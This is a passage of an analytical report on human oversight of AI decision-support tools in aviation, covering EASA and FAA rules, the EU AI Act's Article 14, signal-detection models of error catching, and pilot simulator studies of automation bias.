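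Issue 2 is non-binding guidance. EASA took the first step towards binding rules on November 10, 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for three months of comment, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, that would apply across aviation. In Halldale's undated trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of the industry. The first proposal would also limit how critical an AI system's function can be and ban systems that keep learning in service.

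*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows EASA moving overreliance from the ethics assessment to human factors. It fits better there, because human factors specialists are used to observing how people behave in simulators.

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI. EASA (2026) took comments on it until August 12. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) covers the proposal's opening chapters and describes two new forms of oversight for Level 3. These are remote oversight, where a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, where separate software imitates a human monitor. Such software could be very useful, and its attention wouldn't lapse, but someone would have to check whether it makes the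 same mistakes as the system it monitors.

According to the post, software that makes flying safer overall could also qualify, within limits, for assurance requirements one level lower. The overall benefit of decision support depends on what the human and the software do together, so a credible claim of that benefit would have to include the errors that users failed to catch.

As of December 2026, EASA has adopted neither the 2025 proposal nor Issue 3, which its consultation page still calls "Proposed Issue 3". Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. On that timetable, the levels that matter for the next several years are 1A and 1B. At these levels, the human makes every decision, and errors get through because nobody notices them.

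### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human to decide on.

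The awareness requirement is modest, and a developer could argue that a paragraph in the manual and a training slide meet it. Article 14 requires much more for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. A captain and a dispatcher could provide roughly this kind of check if they didn't share a screen.

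Most of the Act doesn't apply to aviation directly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, as EASA (2026) explained in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. Under the amendment, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management or drones, which leaves room to adapt those requirements. EASA presents the 2025 proposal as its response to them, including Article 14.

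Article 108 does not list airline operations, so the Act may not require EASA to cover a dispatcher's planning tool. EASA plans to go beyond what the Act requires. Its terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules for possible amendment, including those for air operations, maintenance, pilot licences and ground handling.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the Act's high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date will change a pilot's duties by itself, because aviation's version of those duties has to come through EASA's rules.

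### The FAA's position

The FAA has relied on its existing rules to govern AI. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within the established system, introducing AI in steps, and treating models that are fixed before use differently from models that keep learning. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can make it unclear who is responsible. The roadmap is a plan and imposes no duties. A US captain has the same legal responsibility whether the advice came from a neural network or a printed table.

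Existing rules cover some of these tools. Design rule 25.1302, which both the FAA and EASA have, requires cockpit equipment to help crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make with it. But many tablet apps are instead approved as part of an "electronic flight bag". The FAA authorizes the airline to use them, and its guidance allows only apps whose failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety. If an app that ranks diversion airports recommends the wrong one, whether the effect is minor depends on whether the captain notices. An airline that puts such an app in this category is therefore assuming that its pilots will catch the app's errors.

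EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific regulators follows the same reasoning. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if an approved organization, such as a repair shop, fully and independently verifies its output, but the tool does need it if staff rely on the output without such a check. This is sensible as long as the verification happens. However, it also gives companies a reason to describe a quick glance as independent verification, which would leave both the tool and its output without a proper check.

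### No text sets a detection rate

None of these laws and proposals requires anyone to measure how often the human catches the system's errors, or sets a minimum rate. They require a responsible person, an understandable display and a way to intervene. The closest requirement is in Article 15 of the AI Act, under which developers must declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure describes the system without the human overseeing it.

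Suppose a diversion tool's first choice is wrong once in 200 diversions. If crews catch 90% of those errors, a bad choice gets through once in 2,000 diversions; if they catch 40%, about once in 333. The software, the override button and the declared accuracy are identical in both cases. Safety engineers have to show that hardware failures with worse effects are less likely, and they would not accept a backup pump without knowing how often it works.

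Regulators have a reason for treating people differently. In Issue 2, EASA's summary of the guidance on cockpit design describes the probabilities of crew error as impossible to predict. Nobody can list every mistake a crew might make, and a rate measured in a simulator may not hold on a real flight. A required rate could also tempt developers to test with obvious errors. These are objections to a precise target, but they don't rule out requiring developers to plant some wrong recommendations and publish the detection rate and the number of false overrides. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a failure on the 737 MAX show how dangerous it can be for a safety case to depend on human reactions that nobody has tested well enough.

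EASA told the Asia-Pacific regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A measured detection rate would be one of the better answers. The recordings that Issue 2 calls for could also help because they would show when users accepted or rejected advice, but someone would still have to work out which advice was wrong.

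### Responsibility without control

EASA (2025) asked European aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one scenario. Their main concerns included accountability, privacy, safety and the limits of AI performance. They also feared that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over all or part of their tasks. The survey measured opinions about imagined systems, so it can't show that skills will decline. But the concerns about accountability and skills are connected, because someone who is out of practice is less able to correct the machine and will be blamed for failing to.

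Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put a flyable aircraft into a stall. Many accounts blamed the pilots, while Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice for that moment and gave them confusing signals. The case only partly fits her argument, since the crew had working controls but lacked the preparation to use them.

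Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. Green wrote about areas such as courts and public benefits, where staff often have less training and slower feedback than an airline crew. Pilots may well do better, but it is just as reasonable to require evidence that oversight works in a cockpit.

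The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, with full oversight and final responsibility, and it credits the human-centred model with making aviation the safest form of transport. There are good reasons for this view. In an emergency, a crew can't spend time working out who is in charge. Clear authority also lets a captain refuse an instruction from the company, or a suggestion from its software, without asking permission. Official accident investigations aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, which reduces the effect Elish describes, though courts and newspapers may still look for someone to hold responsible.

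The safety record is weaker evidence for the association's position than it looks. Pilots had final authority through decades when engines, radar, training and automation also improved, so the record can't show how much that authority contributed. Pilots also mostly relied on their own assessment of the situation when they used it, drawing on charts, radio calls and weather reports. If software makes that assessment for them, their final authority remains but becomes less useful.

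*When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, offers a practical test. The person responsible needs the information, competence, time and technical means to influence the outcome. In the invented diversion, the captain is competent and can pick any airport, but has only five minutes, and the information is in a message that neither pilot has read.

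## Theory: why people miss errors in a machine they are checking

The value of human oversight depends heavily on how many of the machine's errors the person catches, yet the rules on oversight don't set a detection rate. The value also depends on how often the person rejects good advice, so someone who checks a reliable machine can make the results worse.

### What a human check is worth

Four quantities are enough for a rough calculation:

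- p is the machine's error rate.
- d is the detection rate.
- f is the false-override rate, the share of right recommendations that the person rejects.
- q is the chance that a false override ends badly.

If every missed error ends badly and every caught error ends well, the share of bad outcomes is:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)fq

The first part covers errors that get past the person, and the second covers harm from rejecting good advice.

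Suppose p is 0.02, d is 0.6, f is 0.05 and q is 0.2. In 10,000 recommendations the machine makes 200 errors, of which the person catches 120 and misses 80. The person also rejects 490 of the 9,800 correct recommendations, and 98 of those rejections end badly. The total is 178 bad outcomes, or 0.0178 of all recommendations, barely below the 0.02 that would result if the person accepted everything.

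Only about 20% of the person's overrides (120 of 610) were justified. The person may never find this out, because 392 of the 490 false overrides ended well and probably looked like good judgement.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the example | Bad outcomes per 10,000, machine alone | Bad outcomes per 10,000, with the person | Share of overrides justified |
|---|---|---|---|
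| None | 200 | 178 | 20% |
| Detection rate rises to 90% | 200 | 118 | 27% |
| Detection rate falls to 30% | 200 | 238 | 11% |
| False-override rate falls to 1% | 200 | 100 | 55% |
| False-override rate rises to 10% | 200 | 276 | 11% |
| Half of false overrides end badly | 200 | 325 | 20% |
| Machine's error rate rises to 10% | 1,000 | 490 | 57% |
| Machine's error rate falls to 0.5% | 50 | 120 | 6% |

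The person helps most when the machine makes errors often. The same checking habits cut bad outcomes by half when the machine's error rate is 10%, but more than double them when it is 0.5%. In the original example, the person has to catch at least 49% of the machine's errors to offset the false overrides.

The value of q depends on the flight. A captain who passes over a good airport for an equally good one loses a few minutes, but the same choice could be disastrous if the plane had little fuel left. The formula also counts all bad outcomes equally. An airline would accept many unnecessary delays to prevent one crash, so a serious analysis would weight each outcome by its severity.

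The assumption that every caught error ends well is also optimistic, because a captain who rejects airport A still has to find a better one. If one catch in ten still ended badly, the total would rise from 178 to 190, and the person would lose most of their small advantage.

### Sensitivity and threshold

People usually can't change their detection rate (the share of errors they catch) without also changing their false-override rate (the share of good advice they reject). A captain who becomes more suspicious, for example, raises both. Signal detection theory explains this by treating a checker's ability to tell bad advice from good as separate from their readiness to reject advice.

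Sensitivity is how different right and wrong recommendations look to a given person on a given display. The threshold is how suspicious a recommendation has to look before the person rejects it. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A person who rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones has a sensitivity of about 1.9.

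Here is the same person, with the same sensitivity, at three thresholds. The machine is still wrong 2% of the time.

| Threshold for rejecting | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | Bad outcomes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (very suspicious) | 90% | 27% | 547 |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 178 |
| The one with fewest bad outcomes | 40% | 1.6% | 151 |

So the best threshold lets 60% of the errors through. Catching more of them would cost too many good recommendations.

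The best threshold for overriding the machine gets higher as its errors get rarer. If the machine is wrong only once in 500 times, the threshold with the fewest bad outcomes catches just 7% of its errors, because nearly every answer that looks suspicious is then right. People can therefore miss rare errors more often even when they are paying full attention. This assumes that a missed error is about as bad as a false override that goes wrong. If a missed error could destroy the aircraft, the captain should be much more suspicious.

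People don't appear to set their thresholds this precisely. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested an older theory that people who get a yes-or-no verdict from a machine move their threshold in the direction of the verdict, but by less than they should. If so, they would rely too little on a good machine, whereas the usual worry is that people rely on machines too much.

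Improving the person's sensitivity prevents more bad outcomes than improving their threshold. With a sensitivity of 3, the person could catch 75% of the errors while rejecting only 1% of good advice, which would reduce bad outcomes to 70. A label showing the age of the data could improve sensitivity.

In the invented diversion, a captain who sees only the ranked list has almost no sensitivity to the blocked runway, because a score of 0.78 looks the same whether the data behind it is one minute old or 40 minutes old. At zero sensitivity, a person rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often, whatever their threshold, so telling this captain to be more careful would only send more flights to second-best airports.

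Experience doesn't necessarily help either. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a pilot who diverts five times in twelve years has a 90% chance of never seeing it make a mistake.

### Why two checks can be little better than one

If the captain and the dispatcher each catch 60% of the errors, and their checks are independent, 16% of errors get past both of them (0.4 × 0.4) and together they catch the other 84%.

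Now suppose both people look at the same screen, and 30% of the errors don't appear on it. If each independently spots six out of every seven errors that do appear, each still catches 60% of all errors, but together they catch only 69%. Adding more people can't raise the figure above 70%, because none of them can see the remaining errors on that screen.

Two checkers can miss the same error for reasons other than shared data. A dispatcher who knows that the captain has already accepted airport A may look less carefully for problems, and two people with the same training may both forget to ask about parking. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

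More checkers also mean more false overrides. If the captain and the dispatcher work independently and either can veto a recommendation, together they reject nearly 10% of the correct ones. They catch 84% of the errors, but there are still 223 bad outcomes per 10,000, more than with the machine alone. Talking before they reject anything should prevent some false overrides, provided neither simply defers to the other.

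### The 1993 experiment

Signal detection theory mostly describes people who look at the evidence and misjudge it, but many people who check machines don't look at the evidence. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how this failure to look affects performance.

Forty people took part in a flight simulation on a desktop computer, in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a moving marker on target by hand and manage the fuel. An automated routine handled a third task, watching the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. It missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

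For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected about 33% of the routine's failures, compared with about 82% for those with changing reliability.

The constant condition included people whose machine always performed poorly, so good performance can't fully explain why people missed errors. People seem to settle into a routine when a machine behaves the same way for a long time, whereas changes in its behavior give them a reason to keep looking.

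In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the systems. They detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. So the failures were easy enough to see, and participants in the first experiment missed them because they were busy with the marker and the fuel.

This is strong evidence that competing tasks matter, but the experiment differs from a diversion in important ways. Even with the better routine, participants missed one malfunction in eight, far more than an airline would tolerate, and people would probably do worse with a more reliable machine because its errors would be rarer. On the other hand, nobody's life depended on the simulation. The participants were also looking for faults that the machine had failed to report, so the experiment measured omission errors and didn't test whether people would reject a bad recommendation.

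### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why checking a machine is an awkward job. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It starts with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. That leaves the operator with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection, and with little support for doing them.

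One of those tasks is watching for rare faults. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over this task, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people can tap an "accept" button without checking what they are accepting.

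More recently, *The Sustained Attention Paradox* went further, arguing that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. The half-hour limit applies best to a tool that runs silently through a long flight. A captain choosing an airport in an emergency is unlikely to be bored and instead has too much to do.

The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong. Physical skills and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both decline without use, yet a takeover usually requires more skill than normal operation because the process is behaving abnormally. Bainbridge noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. Their employers relied on skills that the next generation would not have. Dispatchers who have never built a reroute themselves could likewise lack the skill to take over.

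Operators need an up-to-date understanding of the situation as well as skill. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act on minimal information. This is another reason for pilots to keep a plan B ready.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing it properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer may consider more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator can't follow each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement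 should settle a disagreement.

Her argument goes a little too far for a diversion planner, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A captain doesn't have to recalculate 20 routes to see that a runway is blocked. The argument is much stronger for a schedule that moves 80 aircraft and 300 crew members, because no controller could tell by looking whether a better schedule exists.

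Her suggested remedies have drawbacks. If people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when another method would be technically better. It should also fail obviously, because automation that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. She advises against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

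She also describes people relying too little on automation. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In a study she cites, people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

*Ironies of Automation* makes its argument without a new experiment, and some of the technology it describes is no longer used. But in *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) observe that researchers still discuss many of the same issues forty years later.

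### How attention moves away from the machine

Parasuraman and Manzey's review offers a model that connects complacency with automation bias. The model starts with a person's tendency to leave things to the machine, which depends on the person's attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. Whether that tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially workload and competing tasks. Under pressure, the person gives less attention to the raw data behind the machine's output.

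A dispatcher can miss a machine's error in two ways. They may never open the weather chart, or they may open it and look at the storm without taking in what it means for the route. In the second case, a record of the dispatcher's clicks, or even eye movements, would look like a proper check.

The dispatcher then understands the situation less well, usually without consequences. The time saved is also a small reward for not checking, so the tendency not to check gets stronger. A visible failure can make people check more, at least for a while. This is how the model explains the main result of 1993, since people whose automation kept changing were regularly reminded that it could fail.

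If the model is correct, more experience with a tool doesn't solve the problem, because people who use a tool that is nearly always right mostly see it succeed. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do, leaving them with less to spare when a problem suddenly arises. If competing tasks cause people to miss errors, an airline should take work away from the person who checks the machine, but if low workload shrinks their capacity for attention, taking away too much work will do harm.

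The 1993 results fit the competing-tasks explanation better, because people did best when they had only one task. But the simulation was short and had frequent malfunctions, unlike the fifth hour of a quiet night flight, where shrinking capacity is a more plausible explanation. Both explanations could apply to the same crew at different times.

### Is complacency a fault?

The word "complacency" suggests that the person did something wrong. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Someone watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time. Even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some signals, so a missed signal doesn't prove that the person was careless. To show complacency, researchers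 would have to work out how often the person should have checked, and then show that the person checked less often.

Suppose a dispatcher needs two minutes to check a suggested route. The tool is wrong 2% of the time, the check catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error causes an hour of delay. The average check saves 43 seconds of delay (0.02 × 0.6 × 60 minutes). If a minute of delay is worth the same as a minute of the dispatcher's time, skipping the check is sensible. If each missed error causes ten hours of delay, the check saves more than seven minutes on average and is worth doing.

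*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) made a proper version of this calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same whether the automation was reliable or not. Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which seems to support the charge of complacency, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement doesn't fit complacency, which should get worse as people grow used to the machine.

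This is a good reason to be careful with the word, although any such model depends on the penalties researchers build into it. The best pattern for a simulated task may also be a poor guide when one missed signal could kill 200 people. And skipping a check may be sensible for the dispatcher but not for the airline, because the dispatcher saves two minutes on every unchecked route while passengers and other staff suffer most of the harm from an error.

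In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) question whether complacency is a scientific concept. Their first objection is that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. Saying that a crew missed an error because of complacency may only restate that they missed it. Their second objection is that no evidence could prove such an explanation wrong. An investigator could call a crew complacent for checking very little, but could also say that a crew who looked straight at the data were too complacent to take it in. Their third objection is that people apply the concept to situations it was never meant for.

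The railway cases in Aerossurance's article illustrate the third objection. British investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. In one near miss, a team walked along an open line after lunch because they had done it safely that morning. They acted somewhat like a dispatcher who stops opening weather charts, but they weren't monitoring a machine, so a finding about automated gauges doesn't explain what they did. Aerossurance also raises the possibility that "complacency" was just a convenient label.

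Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three concepts that the critics had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports, and can distinguish it from performance. If so, evidence could disprove a claim such as "the crew trusted the tool too much". They also complained that the critics had caricatured their four-stage model of automation as "abracadabra".

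The reply is convincing for trust and workload, which researchers can measure before anyone makes a mistake, but less so for complacency when the only evidence is the mistake itself. The 1993 experiment is less open to this objection because it compared groups and changed one condition at a time, so its result doesn't depend on the term "complacency".

The critics proposed paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. For decision support, this would mean recording which sources a dispatcher opened, when, and which errors got through. Such records are useful, but they may not show why a dispatcher who opened the right chart still missed the storm. Hollnagel and Dekker later argued in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) that variation in how people work is indispensable and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Overrides are one example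 of this variation, and they account for both the catches and the false overrides in the formula. An airline that trains its crews to follow the tool every time will therefore lose both.

The dispute matters most when an airline decides how to respond to a missed error. Supervision or training might help if a dispatcher skipped checks that were clearly worth doing. But if the dispatcher had 30 flights to follow and divided the time sensibly, the airline has to change the workload or the display.

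### When the machine is usually better than its checker

As machines improve, the standard for a useful override rises quickly. The person does more good than harm only if:

d/f > q(1 − p)/p

If q is 0.2 and the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the detection rate has to be about 10 times the false-override rate. The ratio rises to about 40 at an error rate of 0.5% and about 200 at 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, a person who catches 60% of the machine's errors can wrongly reject no more than three in every 1,000 good recommendations. Overriding such a machine on a vague feeling will almost certainly do more harm than good.

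The person is still useful, because a weaker decision-maker may have information the machine lacks. The planner may be better than the captain at weighing fuel, weather and distance, but one radio message about a disabled aircraft can show that its first choice is wrong. The captain should therefore hesitate to override the planner's judgement on factors it already includes, but should override it quickly because of a fact it lacks. To do that, the captain has to know which facts the planner used.

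A useful explanation raises sensitivity by making wrong recommendations look worse and right ones look better. But a language model can write an equally fluent and confident explanation for either, which may only be persuasive. If the explanations make every recommendation look more acceptable, the effect is the same as raising the threshold for rejection, and the person catches fewer errors but also makes fewer false overrides.

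Such explanations may even improve average results. Suppose they move the person in the earlier example from catching 60% of errors and rejecting 5% of good advice to catching 40% and rejecting 1.6%. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, bad outcomes fall from 178 to 151 per 10,000, but if it is wrong 10% of the time, they rise from 490 to 628. A company that tested its explanations only in ordinary conditions, when the machine is rarely wrong, could correctly report better decisions even though its users were catching fewer errors.

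In the invented diversion, a language model working from the 40-minute-old data could generate a clear, accurate explanation of why a long runway suits an aircraft with a hydraulic failure. Reading it would take time that the captain needs for the unread message about the blocked runway.

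## Simulator experiments: pilots and dispatchers given wrong advice

To test whether a convincing display makes people miss errors, researchers can show them a wrong answer in a simulator and count how many act on it. Experiments with professional pilots tend to be small because pilots are hard to recruit and expensive to hire. A few people can therefore change the result, so it helps to know what each group saw and did as well as the percentages.

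### A false fire warning

The best-known test of warnings is a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulated airliner alone. Some automated functions failed without an alarm. For example, a new altitude or heading did not load properly, which the pilot could have seen on the instruments. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, a type of mistake called an omission error.

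Later, the display showed an engine fire message that the other indications did not support. Every pilot who got this message shut down the engine, a commission error. Afterwards, about two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while a real fire can destroy the plane, so it makes sense to shut down an engine even on weak evidence of fire. But the false memories suggest that the pilots believed the evidence was strong. After a real flight, they would have told an investigator about signs of fire that never existed.

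The researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on rules that rely on naming a responsible person. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### A route planner in three versions

A proposed route is harder for a pilot to judge than a fire warning because a reasonable pilot might choose any of several routes. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots use a planning tool on four flights with bad weather ahead. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the tool, then about as long using it while thinking aloud.

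The tool showed a map of the United States with current weather and a one-hour forecast. It could display up to four routes and calculate the fuel, time and best altitudes for each. Ten pilots worked with each version:

- In the drawing version, pilots built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in the fuel and times.
- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
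- In the automatic version, the computer offered a route as soon as the problem appeared, using limits of no turbulence and no rain. Pilots could still change the limits or draw their own route.

The computer's one important weakness was that it treated the forecast as certain. If the forecast put a storm 20 miles from a route, the computer classified the route as clear, while a pilot might ask what would happen if the storm moved. This weakness mattered most on the third flight, where the computer's suggestion was poor.

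| Flight | The computer's suggestion | Drawing version | Request version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North of the storm, passing close to it; reasonable | 2 of 10 chose it | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North of the storm; the most efficient direction | 6 of 10 went north | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | East, between two severe storms; poor | 1 of 10 chose it | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
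| 4 | North of the storm; efficient, but the storm was moving that way | 5 of 10 went north | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early and passed close to the forecast storm. Most pilots who drew their own route stayed further north. To choose the next leg, they had to zoom in on the point where the two paths split, where they could see how near the storm would be. Several then wondered aloud whether it might move. Most pilots in the other two groups viewed the finished route on the national map, where it looked fine.

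Both routes were acceptable, so following the computer was not a mistake, but the difference between the groups was large and very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.004). The suggestion also narrowed the range of routes pilots considered. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes planned paths both north and south of the storm, while none of the other 20 did.

Layton and colleagues had not expected the drawing group to stay further north. They had predicted that, in general, automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not seen that this applied to this flight. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the same uncertainty as the pilots who used the computer's suggestions.

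The second flight showed a benefit of the computer's help. The storm to the south looked smaller, but a southern route ran into headwinds, took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, compared with only one pilot in the other two groups. Three pilots in the drawing group had not opened the wind display. People who do the whole job themselves also miss things, and a tool that searches many routes can prevent some of those errors.

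### The poor route to San Antonio

The third flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, some with tops at 43,000 feet, well above the 33,000 feet the aircraft could reach. The computer automatically suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that could grow and close the gap. A route to the west was better, and the computer would suggest it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

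Four pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with three with the request version and one with the drawing version. Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that pilots trusted the machine and stopped thinking, because it doesn't fit how the pilots behaved. By the usual measures of effort, the pilots with the automatic version were the most thorough. Nine of those ten pilots worked out routes in more than one direction on this flight, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the request group. All 30 pilots opened the radar display.

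The pilots went wrong in how they compared the options. Several pilots with the automatic version looked at the suggested eastern route and then produced a western one. They checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount on the last third of the flight, and rejected it. No other route occurred to them, so they took the eastern one and showed no sign of having considered that the storms beside it might grow.

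These pilots had rejected the better route because of one flaw, and accepted the worse route without checking it as closely. In this shortcut, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, a person discards any option that fails on one point instead of weighing all the points together. The turbulence was also a smaller problem than it seemed, since a pilot with the request version found the same turbulence on a western route, planned a higher altitude for that leg, and kept the route.

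The pilot didn't have to trust the computer's suggestion to choose it, because rejecting the alternatives left it as the only option. This is a particular danger with a ranked list. A captain who looks for faults in airports B and C will usually find some, and may then go back to A, the top-ranked airport, without having looked for faults there.

The one pilot who chose the eastern route with no suggestion from the computer also used elimination by aspects. He picked his next waypoint by avoiding the nearest storm, did the same at the following waypoint, and ended up heading for the gap. In the debriefing, he and one of the pilots who had accepted the computer's suggestion said that the western route was clearly better. Both apparently knew enough to reject the eastern route but hadn't used that knowledge when they chose.

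Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, and they are right that it gives a designer little to work with. Knowing that pilots trust the tool too much leads to a warning label, while knowing that they never zoomed in on the part of the route that mattered leads to a different display. But "overreliance" still describes the result accurately, because four pilots followed the machine when it was wrong, and careful work along the way didn't change the route they chose.

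Their account of the pilots' thinking is also less certain than their counts. They developed it afterwards from what people said while working, and people don't say everything they think. It fits the first flight best, where almost everyone in a group behaved the same way.

### Four pilots against one

*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, NASA's report on the same experiment, states the result more strongly in its abstract, where one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The counts were four pilots and one. If the automatic suggestion had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). Combining the two groups that could get suggestions, in which seven of 20 pilots accepted the amendment, gives almost the same probability.

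The poor route is therefore weak evidence on its own. The first flight is much stronger evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots look at, and the third is a plausible example of the harm this can do. The 40% comes from ten people and one storm, and at least one pilot in ten might have chosen that route anyway, so quoting it as the rate at which pilots accept bad advice would be a mistake.

Drawing a route by hand also had risks. One pilot in the drawing group avoided the gap by going around the eastern side of the weather, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. Others made six attempts before they settled on a plan, and they might not have had time for that in an emergency.

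The fourth flight shows that experimenters can't always say which choice is wrong. Going north of an isolated storm near Dallas saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north, and pilots usually prefer to pass upwind of a storm. Ten of the 30 went south, and most of the rest went north. Counting every departure from the computer's route as a false override would have marked those ten wrong for giving up a little time and fuel in exchange for more safety.

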